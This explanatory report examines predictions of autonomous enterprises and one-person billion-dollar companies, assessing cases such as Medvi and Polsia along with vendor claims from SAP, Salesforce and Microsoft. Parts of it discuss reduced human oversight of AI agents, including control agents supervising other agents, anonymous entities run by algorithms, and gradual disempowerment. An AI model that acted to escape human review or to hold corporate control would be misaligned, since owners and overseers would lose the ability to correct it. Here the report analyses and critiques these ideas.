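# The autonomous enterprise and the one-person billion-dollar company: industry predictions and the evidence

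## What an autonomous enterprise is, and who predicts one

An autonomous enterprise is a company in which software carries out most operations and decisions without a person acting on each one. In 2026 the people using the term are mostly sellers of business software. SAP (2026), the German company whose programs handle accounting, purchasing and personnel for large firms, made it the theme of its annual customer conference in May. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, goes further and expects a billion-dollar company with one person in it, as Confino (2024) reported in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* Some founders already advertise companies with no humans at all. Writers on AI risk fear that the same handover of work will lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them in many small steps, each reasonable on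 its own.

### AI agents

All of these predictions depend on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, browsers, code and payment accounts. An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a preset limit on the number of steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide first published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes most agents as little more than this loop.

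Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. A simple chatbot can explain the refund policy, but a clerk has to do the rest. A fixed script can issue the refund, but only by following its programmer's rules. If those rules require a valid order number and a purchase less than thirty days old, a customer who leaves out the order number gets a form letter. An agent reads the email, searches the order records for the customer's name, compares the case with the written policy, asks for a photograph if it needs one, issues the refund and writes back to the customer, all without anyone having specified that sequence in advance.

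OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit agents, because it requires judgement about exceptions. It recommends that a person oversee large refunds and payments, but only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

The line between agents and scripts is less clear in the products on sale. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" where programmers have fixed the path and the model only fills in parts of it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 widely used products and declined to choose among the competing definitions. They looked instead for four properties:

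- autonomy, meaning that the system can do most of a task without continuous input from the user
- goal complexity, which they tested as at least three tool uses in pursuit of a goal that nobody had broken down into steps
- the ability to change things in the outside world, and not merely to converse
- generality, or the ability to cope with vague instructions and new tasks

Thirteen of the 30 products were platforms for automating business work, which typically let a customer draw a workflow and place an agent at some of its steps. By Anthropic's test, much of what companies buy as agents is therefore partly workflow. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) argues that "agentic AI" in business refers in practice to a way of delivering software as a multi-step service inside a company's processes, and that autonomy does not particularly distinguish it. A vendor's claim to have hundreds of agents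 therefore does not by itself show that they work autonomously.

By late 2026 agents are ordinary commercial products. SAP announced more than 200 of them in May, for finance, purchasing, supply chains, personnel and customer relations. The business magazine Raconteur cites a 2026 report by Anthropic, which sells agents, in which 57 percent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and 16 percent used them for processes that cross team boundaries. Many of these systems can run unattended. Staufer and colleagues, whose survey of 30 products closed at the end of 2025, name six business platforms whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then finish the task without human involvement. Only four of the 30 products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The models have improved since then. Financial results are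 harder to find, and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, conceded in his May speech that almost every company now uses AI but sees only limited return.

### Four kinds of company

Four labels recur in the predictions, and they count different things.

| Label | Meaning | What it counts | Who remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous enterprise | Software carries out most operations and decisions without a person acting on each one | Decisions | Owners, managers, and staff who check results |
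| Agentic enterprise | A company redesigns its work around AI agents that people supervise | No fixed number; often agents per supervisor | Supervisors, specialists, frontline staff |
| One-person billion-dollar company | One human worker, and a valuation of at least $1 billion | Employees | The founder, plus any contractors and outside firms |
| Zero-human company | A business advertises that it has no human staff or no human decision-makers | Employees or decision-makers, depending on the advertiser | Usually an owner, who often does some of the work |

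In practice the first two overlap, and all of the accounts here keep people at the top. Klein's description of the autonomous enterprise as one "where agents run the business" sounds like a company without managers, but in Techzine's *SAP launches the Autonomous Enterprise at Sapphire 2026*, agents execute the processes while people set the direction and verify the work. SAP elsewhere promises to keep people in control of critical decisions. The consultancy McKinsey uses the term "agentic organization", and its September 2025 article of that name, *The agentic organization*, describes a team of two to five people supervising 50 to 100 specialised agents that run a whole process, such as closing the books. In *AI is the Strategy*, the management scholars Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) compare what they call an autonomous business model to a self-driving car, in which the software drives but the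 owners choose the destination and can step in during an emergency.

A company is called a one-person company if it has only one person on its payroll, even if contractors and outside firms also work for it. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would put an asterisk next to any one-person billion-dollar company that got there by hiring contractors. Polsia is a service that builds and runs online businesses with agents, and its founder, Ben Broca (some interviewers call him Ben Cera), is its only employee. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that he also relies on a "virtual team", in which a law firm can act as his general counsel and an outside company can supply his infrastructure staff.

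"Zero-human" is an even looser term, because it is applied to companies that still involve people. Mixergy's interview *Polsia* is introduced with a description of Broca's firm as a zero-human company, alongside an introduction to its human founder. Paperclip, free software that arranges agents into an organisation chart with a chief executive and engineers, is marketed to "zero-human companies", but the marketing also tells the user, "You're the board." By default, the agents need that person's approval to recruit more agents, and the chief executive agent cannot carry out a strategy that the person has not reviewed.

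In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026), the sociologist Jerry Davis warns about companies with no human in charge at all. He draws on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that American company law makes it easy to set up an anonymous legal entity and put an algorithm in control of it. The algorithm could then exercise the entity's rights to own property and sign contracts. Davis thinks legislatures could prevent this by barring non-human owners and directors.

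Davis also gives the best reason not to measure control by headcount. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and about eight million drivers who are not employees, or roughly 340 drivers for each employee. Software, rather than human managers, hires, evaluates, pays and dismisses such drivers. A business can therefore involve millions of people and leave few of the decisions about them to a person. Polsia's only employee, by contrast, can overrule anything.

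### In the loop and above the loop

People who debate control often describe the remaining staff as "in the loop" or "above the loop". A person in the loop approves individual actions, while a person above the loop sets goals and policies and reviews exceptions. In the refund case, a clerk in the loop reads each proposed refund and clicks "approve". A manager above the loop might allow the agent to pay anything under $100 and check once a week the cases the system flagged as odd. Some writers, including Raconteur, use "on the loop" to mean much the same as "above the loop".

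Use of the phrase "above the loop" varies. In McKinsey's podcast *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, the senior partner Alexis Krivkovich illustrates it with work for the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court. Agents that learned from closed cases assemble the timeline, weigh both sides and propose a decision, and a human then decides whether to agree. But someone who rules on every case is approving individual actions, and so is still in the loop by the stricter definition. The compliance officers in McKinsey's article fit the phrase better, since they define policies and monitor outliers instead of reviewing line by line.

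McKinsey would move people up into a supervisory role so that they provide enough oversight to manage the risk "without pulling agents back to human speed". It admits that the supply of human oversight will ultimately limit how many agents a company can use. Part of its answer is to use control agents, which are AI agents that check or block other agents' actions. People keep final accountability for the agents' work in this design, but no longer see most of it.

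### Valuation, revenue, run rate and profit

Claims about money need as much care as claims about headcount. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company. If a fund pays $10 million for one percent of a startup, the startup is valued at $1 billion and investors call it a unicorn, although it has received only $10 million. Revenue is what customers pay over some period. Profit is revenue minus costs, which for a business run by agents include the cost of the AI models.

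A company's valuation can be hundreds of times its revenue. Clark's *‘Truly extraordinary’: Unicorn Startups Boast 300X Valuations* describes Orca Security, a cybersecurity startup valued in 2021 at $1.2 billion on about $4 million of annualised revenue. At that ratio of 300 to 1, a founder needs only about $3.3 million of annualised revenue to have a billion-dollar company, compared with $100 million at a ratio of 10 to 1.

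Run rate causes the most confusion. It projects current revenue over a longer period, usually a year, as First Round Review's *Run Rate* explains. A shop that takes in $100,000 in its first month has an annual run rate of $1.2 million, though it has earned only $100,000 so far. Annual recurring revenue is meant to be stricter. It is typically the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, according to Palazzolo's *AI Startups’ Revenue Disclosures Get Worse*, which finds that startups are blurring such measures.

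Polsia's figures, none of which is a profit, show how easily a run rate can be mistaken for money earned. The headline of Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* suggests money already earned, but in the interview the founder gives a run rate of almost $800,000 for something he had just launched. By March 2026 he was reporting a run rate of $4.5 million, or about $375,000 a month, and later $10 million. He told Warner, in *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, that some of this revenue, such as payments for domain names, does not recur, and that about half of customers leave in the first month. He added that many of them sign up just to look around, which is plausible for a much-discussed new product but also makes one month's revenue a poor guide to the next twelve.

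### Who makes the predictions, and what they sell

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that agents run on. Anthropic warns its customers that agents cost more to run than simpler systems, and what customers pay to run them is revenue for the laboratories. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, which defines the agent for executives, is about using OpenAI's own agents.

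Business software vendors sell the systems in which the agents work. Klein attributed the poor returns on AI to models' lack of knowledge about a company's data and processes, and in the same speech he launched a platform that is supposed to provide that knowledge. The chip maker Nvidia also promotes agentic AI and stands to benefit from its adoption, as *Validity Is What You Need* points out.

Consultancies sell the reorganisation. According to Krivkovich, more than 80 percent of companies say they do not yet see their AI investments affecting profits. McKinsey recommends redesigning whole processes, a service it sells. Consultancies also publish maturity models, which describe stages that they say companies progress through. They and the vendors often appear together. For example, KPMG's global head of advisory spoke during SAP's keynote, and Accenture will help SAP's customers with the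 most complex migrations.

Chief executives who buy AI have other motives. Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify told staff in 2025 to ask whether AI could do a job before they opened a position for a human. If it can, the employer saves wages, and Davis argues that the stock market rewards layoffs either way. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who now runs a company that advises people on adapting to AI, stated the employer's wish most bluntly when he wrote that the ideal number of human employees in any company is zero. *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the economist Alex Imas, who says this is "trivially true" of a single business, but that if nobody works, nobody has money to buy what the businesses make. He thinks technology executives miss this partly because they are judged on the products they release, which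 keeps them focused on supply.

A founder's company often serves as an advertisement for its product. Amos Bar-Joseph's Swan AI sells agents that find sales leads, and its three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone. Polsia charges $50 a month plus 20 percent of the revenue of the businesses it runs, and every story about its lone employee demonstrates the product. Broca admitted to Garfinkle that staying alone was becoming "almost like an odd performance". The venture capitalists who discuss one-person companies invest in startups, so they gain if the idea attracts founders and capital.

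A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Sellers see customers' results before outsiders do, and some say things that lose them business. Anthropic, for example, advises readers of its guide to look for the simplest solution, which "might mean not building agentic systems at all". Klein's and Krivkovich's admissions about poor returns are weaker evidence of candour, because each leads directly to something their firms sell. Staufer and colleagues cite McKinsey's estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030. They caution that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, but similarly don't dismiss them, accepting them as a sign that interest in agents has risen sharply.

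## The one-person billion-dollar company: the prediction and the companies said to fulfil it

The one-person billion-dollar company is the easiest of these predictions to test because it includes a headcount and a sum of money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also given a date of 2026.

### What Altman and Amodei predicted

Altman raised the idea in an interview with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, which Confino reported in February 2024. He said that he and other technology chief executives had a "betting pool" in their group chat on the year the first such company would appear. *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (Armstrong, 2024) quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Altman first predicts ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon". That was a much safer prediction, since Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for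 $1 billion in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman said it was "probably possible now" to start a one-person company that would go on to be worth more than a billion dollars, according to Fortune. This claim sounds bolder than the bet, but it is harder to disprove because a company founded that month could take ten years to reach that valuation.

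Amodei had just unveiled Anthropic's most powerful models at its developer conference in May 2025 when someone asked him when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. He answered "2026", according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company Staffed By*. The subject came up again at the following year's conference, in a conversation Anthropic published as *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026). Eastern Eye reported that he still thought such a company could emerge before the end of the year.

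Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and none of the companies that journalists have put forward has both a single worker and a billion-dollar valuation. Altman nevertheless told the New York Times in April that he appeared to have won his bet because of a company called Medvi.

In 2024, the venture capitalists James Currier of NFX and Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners told Confino that the first one-person billion-dollar company was likely to make consumer software, because a founder can build it once and then spend most of the remaining effort on finding users. Gurevich also suggested an online shop selling directly to consumers. He thought software for large companies was less suitable because the buyers expect regular customer service and tighter security, and he doubted that the company would sell AI itself. Currier said that he knew few people who didn't believe a one-person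 company could reach that value, but that he preferred a company of three because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

### The argument for it

A founder hires people because the company has more work than one person can do and some of it takes skills the founder lacks. Armstrong reasons that if agents can do the work of a designer, an engineer or a salesperson, the founder can hand that work to the agents and concentrate on whatever gives the company its advantage.

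Maor Shlomo did much of this at Base44, a service that builds software from a customer's description. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Shlomo tracked where his time went and then built agents to take over the work. One agent sifted customer feedback for product ideas, another looked for flaws in the design, and others ran quality tests. A product manager, a quality engineer and a developer would normally share those jobs.

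Each new employee creates some coordination work for the others, who have to recruit, brief and manage the newcomer and keep each other informed. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to one another, and a team of 50 contains 1,225. A founder working alone has no colleagues to persuade, although the agents still need instructions and checking. Ben Broca of Polsia relishes being able to make whatever decisions he wants, according to the opening of a Wall Street Journal article on solo founders, carried by The Currency.

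The founder's remaining work is to decide what to build and for whom, and to judge whether the result is good enough. Unlike customer service or bookkeeping, much of this work does not grow with the number of customers. Choosing a design takes about as long for a thousand users as for ten million. And since another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, revenue can in principle grow a thousandfold while the founder does roughly the same job.

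Most of this has precedents. WhatsApp had roughly 55 employees when Facebook agreed in 2014 to pay up to $19 billion for it, or about $345 million per employee. At that ratio, a billion-dollar company would need three people. Markus Frind ran the dating site Plenty of Fish as its only employee in 2008 and made $10 million in profit without using language models. But he had about 75 employees by 2015, when he sold it for $575 million.

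The step about judgement is the weakest. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students tried to build startups with AI agents. The agents did individual tasks well and sped up brainstorming, but the students lacked the specialised knowledge to tell whether the results were good. Eggers told Nolan that they were "kind of taking it on faith". A founder who can judge code may likewise be unable to judge a tax return. Vasant Dhar, who studies trust in AI at the same university, expects most founders not to use AI for the riskiest work, such as analysing a contract with a major client.

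Shlomo's experience supports the same conclusion. He built a customer support bot but shut it down after two weeks, because reading the complaints himself kept him close to the product. He had nobody to watch the servers overnight, so he set an alarm for every two or three hours, and one night this let him catch a failure within ten minutes. He eventually sold the company, partly because he lacked the marketing expertise to make it global. Better agents could fairly easily monitor servers overnight, but it is less clear that they could supply expertise that the founder would have no way of checking.

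Agents also cost money. According to Eggers, AI bills at small startups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, comparable to the salaries of the employees the agents replace, though a founder can cut AI spending faster than payroll and doesn't have to give up equity for it. Imitation may be a larger problem. If one person can build a product in four months with rented tools, others can too, and competition will push down the price. A billion-dollar company therefore needs something its rivals cannot produce themselves, such as a trusted name or a large customer base.

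### Coase and the shrinking payroll

A falling headcount does not by itself show that AI has replaced anyone, because the company may be buying work that its employees used to do. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because buying each piece of work on the open market has its own costs. Someone has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. Employing people avoids many of these costs but brings others, because managers must organise the work and they make more mistakes as the firm grows. On Coase's account, a firm expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task outside.

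Suppose a startup needs ten hours of legal work a month. If finding a reliable lawyer for each question is slow and expensive, the startup may employ one. If a website makes it easy to hire a lawyer by the hour, the startup will do that instead, and its headcount will be one lower even though a lawyer still does the work.

Startups were getting smaller well before AI agents. Eggers told Nolan that a typical one-year-old company had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago and three or four a couple of years ago. This was partly because startups could more easily hire outside contractors for marketing, law and design. An AI model is another outside service, built and maintained by another company's employees.

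Under Coase's theory, agents could make companies either smaller or larger. He noted that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it outside. Agents make it cheaper to use contractors by writing the contracts, but they also make it cheaper to manage a large staff by scheduling and checking work. The best figure so far on the net effect comes from Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, who analysed 50,000 startups. He found that those centred on AI had on average 25 percent fewer employees than conventional ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026.

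### Medvi

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the company that Altman thought had won him his bet. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, started it from his house in Los Angeles in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. He used the tools to write the software and the website's text, make the advertisements, answer customers and analyse the results. The New York Times profiled him on 2 April 2026 and reported sales of $401 million in 2025, the company's first full year. Gallagher had by then hired his brother, and the newspaper called Medvi "a $1.8 billion company with just two employees".

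The $1.8 billion was a projection of Medvi's sales in 2026. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* points out that, by the profile's own account, Medvi has raised no outside money, has no official valuation and is "technically not" a one-person company. The sales seem to be real, since the Times said it had seen the company's accounts. A $1 billion valuation would be only about two and a half times Medvi's 2025 sales. Whether anyone would pay that much depends on how much of the revenue Medvi keeps after paying its suppliers and whether it can keep selling the same products.

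Other companies do most of the medical work. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Gallagher relies on two firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, for doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. He also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. In a lawsuit against OpenLoop, a customer alleges that Medvi is one of at least a dozen nearly identical online storefronts that use OpenLoop's services. If that is right, Medvi itself mainly finds customers, and Coase's theory of the firm would explain why such a company needs only two employees.

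Its legal position is shaky. The drugs are compounded, meaning a pharmacy mixes them itself instead of dispensing the approved product. US law generally forbids pharmacies to copy approved drugs but makes exceptions, including during shortages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the shortages of the two main injected drugs over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026, the day before the Times profile, the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents why the added ingredient makes a significant difference for that patient.

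The FDA had already sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February. It objected that the website falsely suggested Medvi made the drugs itself, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" wrongly implied FDA approval. The agency warned that failure to correct these claims could lead to seizure of the products or a court injunction. Medvi said in a statement on 8 April that the website belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer that earns commission on sales, and that Medvi had never received a letter. Buntz notes that the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" and cited an email address in Medvi's name.

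When Buntz searched Facebook's advertising library on 3 April, he found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi, many of them under the names of doctors who apparently do not exist, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of the advertising. He said Medvi's policy was either to disclose AI portrayals of doctors or not to use them, and that the company worked to take down advertisements that broke this rule. The number of active advertisements soon fell to about 2,800. Medvi said in a statement that it had only "recently become aware" of the problem, but five days earlier Gallagher had publicly defended the images as no different from stock photographs of doctors.

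Medvi had also used AI to put new faces on weight-loss photographs taken from elsewhere on the internet. The Times described this as a shortcut that Gallagher had since fixed. According to Techdirt, the technology magazine Futurism later found the same patient names on Medvi's site beside pictures of different people, and some of those pictures showed signs of AI generation.

Medvi was still trading in April and claimed more than 500,000 patients on its homepage. On 10 April it removed from its website the two doctors Buntz had asked for comment. It also faced a class action in California over spam sent by affiliates. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each unlawful email and estimate that at least 100,000 people received them. That would be at least $100 million, or a quarter of Medvi's 2025 sales, though a court may award much less or nothing.

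Techdirt concludes that Medvi's success has "very little to do with" AI beyond producing deceptive advertisements faster. This probably goes too far, because Gallagher says AI also wrote the software and handled customer service, and without it he would presumably have needed more staff or contractors. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* more usefully distinguishes AI that does employees' work from AI that fabricates doctors and patients. The accounts that the Times saw establish how much Medvi sold, but not how many of those sales depended on the fabrications.

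### Polsia

Polsia fits the one-person description better, though its revenue is far smaller. A customer gives it an idea for a business, and its agents build the product, fix bugs, answer support requests and run advertising campaigns. They work every night and email the customer an account of what they did and plan to do next. Broca told Garfinkle that he wants to give the "99%" of people outside the technology industry a chance to start companies. He runs Polsia in much the same way, with AI answering his email, debugging the code, signing up subscribers and granting refunds.

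Broca launched the company in December 2025. By the end of July 2026 he had more than 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year. Ten thousand customers paying the basic $50 a month would bring in $6 million over a full year, so reaching $10 million would require either more customers or substantial income from other charges, such as Polsia's 20 percent share of its customers' revenue.

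The company's costs show the limits of replacing staff with paid AI services. Broca was using Anthropic's Claude to handle customers' requests, and because Anthropic charges by use, he lost money on some accounts. According to The Asia Business Daily, he switched to a free, openly available Chinese model. Such models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the switch may have reduced quality only slightly, but competitors can download the same model.

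Sceptics mainly complain that Polsia's customers leave quickly and that it produces slop, meaning low-quality AI output in bulk. They point out that the company's name is "AI slop" spelled backwards. Mixergy collected these complaints for its second interview with Broca. He called the work a learning process and said he had heard the criticism "loud and clear", which concedes the complaint about quality more than it answers it.

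Broca could defend Polsia's loss of customers better than he seems to have done. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) analyses startups incorporated through Atlas, a service of the payments company Stripe. Among those with a single founder, nearly 30 percent of customers returned the following month at the most successful tenth of companies, compared with only 8 percent at middling ones. Broca says Polsia keeps about half its customers, which looks good by comparison, although Carey's figures include businesses that make one-off sales and so don't expect customers back every month.

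How close Polsia is to a billion-dollar valuation depends on what multiple of its revenue investors will pay. At 25 times the $10 million in revenue that Broca expects for 2026, it would be worth $250 million. To reach $1 billion at that multiple, it would need $40 million a year, or about 67,000 customers if all of them had basic subscriptions. Broca would have to sign up many more than that, because half of new customers leave within a month. At 100 times expected revenue, Polsia would already be worth $1 billion. Investors have paid higher multiples for fashionable startups, so the prediction could come true just because investors became more enthusiastic, even if one person could do no more than before.

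### Base44, Swan AI and ChatPRD

Base44 has the best-documented price of any of these companies because the website company Wix bought it. Shlomo had previously built a data business with more than 100 staff and wanted to see what he could do without them. He launched Base44 in February 2025 after four months of work, took nearly $1.5 million in subscriptions within a month, and sold it in June for $80 million. That price was high for less than a year's work, but it was only 8 percent of a billion dollars.

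Swan AI, a sales software company, has three founders, so it could not fulfil the prediction even if it reached its target of $30 million in recurring revenue without hiring. At 25 times revenue, it would then be worth $750 million, or $250 million per founder. Claire Vo's ChatPRD, which helps product managers write specifications, has more than 100,000 users. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Vo says she is its only full-time human employee and works with nine AI agents that have separate jobs. One agent, Sam, replies to sales enquiries, and another, Polly, manages her calendar.

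### Solo businesses in the statistics

Individual success stories are weak evidence of how often founders succeed, and the statistics are mixed. Stripe, which processes payments for many small businesses, counted thousands of people running businesses alone with revenue above $1 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that the number with revenue above $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe does not attribute all of this growth to AI. It earns money when people start companies, but its counts come from its own payment records, and few outsiders have comparable data.

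Typical founders are doing worse. Carey found that the median solo startup formed through Atlas in 2025 earned 23 percent less in its first six months than the median one a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19 percent. Top founders made about 34 times as much as the median founder four years ago and 61 times as much in 2025. One plausible explanation is that AI tools have drawn in many people who can now build a product but cannot sell it. Carey's comparison of what successful and ordinary founders do differently covers only startups with at least two years of revenue data, so it leaves out the worst outcomes.

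The same comparison contradicts some of the venture capitalists' expectations. The top tenth of solo founders were nearly 30 percent more likely than middling ones to sell to businesses, and about twice as likely to build products that depend on AI. But at the 99th percentile, revenue was nearly the same with or without AI products. Startups with several founders also tend to pull ahead of solo ones. After two years, the top tenth of them earned 53 percent more than the top tenth of solo startups, even after allowing for investment. The gap was only 5 percent among the top one percent of companies that had taken no outside money, which is the most encouraging of these figures for anyone hoping to build a very large company alone.

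A solo founder starts a company without co-founders, but may later hire many employees. Carey reports that solo founders set up 63 percent of the corporations formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. Solo Founders (2026), an organisation that publishes an annual report on such companies, puts the share at just over a third of new US companies, using data from Carta, whose software tracks who owns a startup's shares. Atlas and Carta have different customers, and Carta's probably include more startups that expect to raise money from investors. *Solo Founder Startups Are Booming*, published by Entrepreneur Loop, shows that investors still favour teams. Solo-led companies made up 30 percent of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7 percent of the cash raised that year in rounds that set a share price. This matters for the prediction because most startups get their valuation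 from such rounds.

A change of method complicates US government figures on businesses without employees. The Census Bureau used to assume that any business above a certain revenue had staff, and classified it as an employer even if its owner reported having none. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that the number of high-earning solo businesses rose sharply when the bureau raised the thresholds in 2022, so some of these businesses had existed before but had been counted as employers. The bureau counted 29.8 million businesses without employees, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, or an average of roughly $57,000 each.

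Tedeschi and colleagues, who work for Stripe, make a good case that the more recent growth is real. Applications to start businesses have surged since late 2024, while applications from businesses likely to hire have stayed fairly flat. A similar surge in 2020 coincided with a government loan scheme that gave people a reason to register companies that did nothing, but no comparable scheme exists now. New businesses are also growing faster. The share that took $1 million within a year of joining Stripe was about 30 percent higher for businesses that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023, and roughly three times as high as for those that joined in 2019. That last comparison covers all businesses, because Stripe cannot tell at sign-up which ones have employees.

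### What would count as fulfilling the prediction

Neither Altman nor Amodei set out rules, so whether a company fulfils the prediction depends partly on how one counts people. Amodei's questioner asked about "one human employee", and Polsia passes that test despite its outside law firm and infrastructure supplier. Medvi fails because it also employs Gallagher's brother. If Gallagher had engaged him as a contractor instead, Medvi would have had one employee and done the same business. A stricter rule would count everyone who works mainly for the company, whoever pays them. It would also settle how to treat part-time staff, which Vo's description of herself as the only full-time employee leaves open.

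The term "billion-dollar company" also needs a definition. Revenue, let alone projected revenue, does not count as a valuation. The most reliable valuation comes from a completed sale of the whole company, like Base44's, because the buyer pays the full amount. An investment round is weaker evidence because investors pay for only a small part of the company.

Whether a company fits the prediction also depends on when it must have only one employee. Plenty of Fish had one employee when it was already very profitable and dozens by the time Frind sold it. Altman's remark of August 2025, about starting a one-person company that "will go on to be worth" a billion dollars, could be read to include a founder who hires people along the way. Amodei's forecast is harder to read that way, since it requires a company to have one employee and a billion-dollar valuation at the same time, by 31 December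 2026.

Medvi and Polsia do not meet even the lenient version of these rules, which counts only the payroll and accepts any investor's price. A founder could meet it fairly soon by hiring everyone else as contractors and selling a small stake to an enthusiastic fund at a billion-dollar valuation. That would satisfy the prediction's wording but be poor evidence for Altman's larger claim that AI makes such a company possible. It would be better evidence if someone paid a billion dollars for a business that one person had run with AI agents doing the work that contractors and outside firms do for Medvi.

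## What software vendors mean by the agentic enterprise

Most companies that buy AI agents already have employees, often thousands of them. Software vendors predict a more cautious change for these customers than Altman does. In an agentic enterprise, employees stay and direct software that does a growing share of the work.

### Salesforce and "digital labor"

Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to record their customers, sales and complaints. In October 2024 it released Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work inside that software. Salesforce's *Welcome to the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) set out a larger vision, in which AI "elevates people rather than replacing them". In that vision, customer service never closes, no sales lead goes unanswered, and every employee has an AI partner.

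Marc Benioff, the chief executive, also talks about "digital labor", which fits that promise awkwardly. In an essay for Salesforce, he wrote that companies of every size could build a "digital labor force" and reduce their costs. His favourite example is Salesforce's own help line, which handles about 32,000 calls a week. According to Cloud Wars, he said that employees used to take over about 10,000 of these calls and that Agentforce cut the number to 5,000. Agents now finish about 84 percent of the calls, but 22,000 calls a week already needed no employee before Agentforce. The improvement was therefore 5,000 calls, or 16 percent of the total. Salesforce has since cut its support staff, so some of this labour did replace people.

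In 2026 Salesforce began calling itself the "complete operating system for the Agentic Enterprise". It also made its data available in other companies' AI tools. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that a plugin announced in December lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT, and that similar links exist for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. With such links, employees of an agentic enterprise may eventually have little reason to open Salesforce itself.

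### Microsoft's Frontier Firm

Microsoft's name for the agentic enterprise is the Frontier Firm, a company that is "AI-operated but human-led". Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) introduced it with a survey of 31,000 office workers in 31 countries and described three phases:

1. Every employee has an AI assistant that helps with the same work as before.
2. Agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific tasks at a person's direction, such as drafting the plan for a product launch.
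3. People set the direction and agents run entire business processes, with people "checking in as needed".

In the third phase, people oversee the agents' work. Microsoft gives the example of a supply chain in which agents handle all the logistics while an employee resolves exceptions and manages supplier relationships. The company expected every organisation to be on its way to becoming a Frontier Firm within two to five years, though many would be in all three phases at once.

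Employees of such a firm become "agent bosses", who build, delegate to and manage agents. Even new recruits are managers from their first day. The firm has to find the right "human-agent ratio", because too few agents waste people's time and too many overwhelm their judgement. Microsoft thinks the ratio depends on the task and suggests no number. It advises companies to "hire your first digital employees", give them defined roles and measure their performance. Of the managers surveyed, 45 percent were considering keeping their headcount and adding digital labor, and 33 percent were considering using AI to reduce headcount.

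Microsoft's evidence that Frontier Firms do better is weak. It identified 844 managers at such firms among the 9,037 it surveyed, and 71 percent of them said their company was thriving, compared with 39 percent of workers globally. But this compares managers with workers of every rank, and managers tend to be more positive about their companies. Microsoft also counted a company as a Frontier Firm only if the manager had seen some return on AI and believed that agents were key to getting more, which excluded any company where agents had disappointed everyone.

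A year later, Microsoft was less insistent on the third phase. *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) describes four ways of working with AI. The worker can be an author who asks AI for occasional help, an editor who corrects its drafts, a director who hands over whole tasks, or an orchestrator who designs a system of agents that report exceptions. Microsoft advises companies to match each kind of work to one of these, and says explicitly that the goal is not to move everything to the fourth.

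Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) says that the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in a year. An agent counts as active if someone used it on at least one day in the past 28, or if it completed one run by itself. The figure therefore shows that many people are building and trying agents, but not how much work they have handed over.

### SAP, ServiceNow and Palantir

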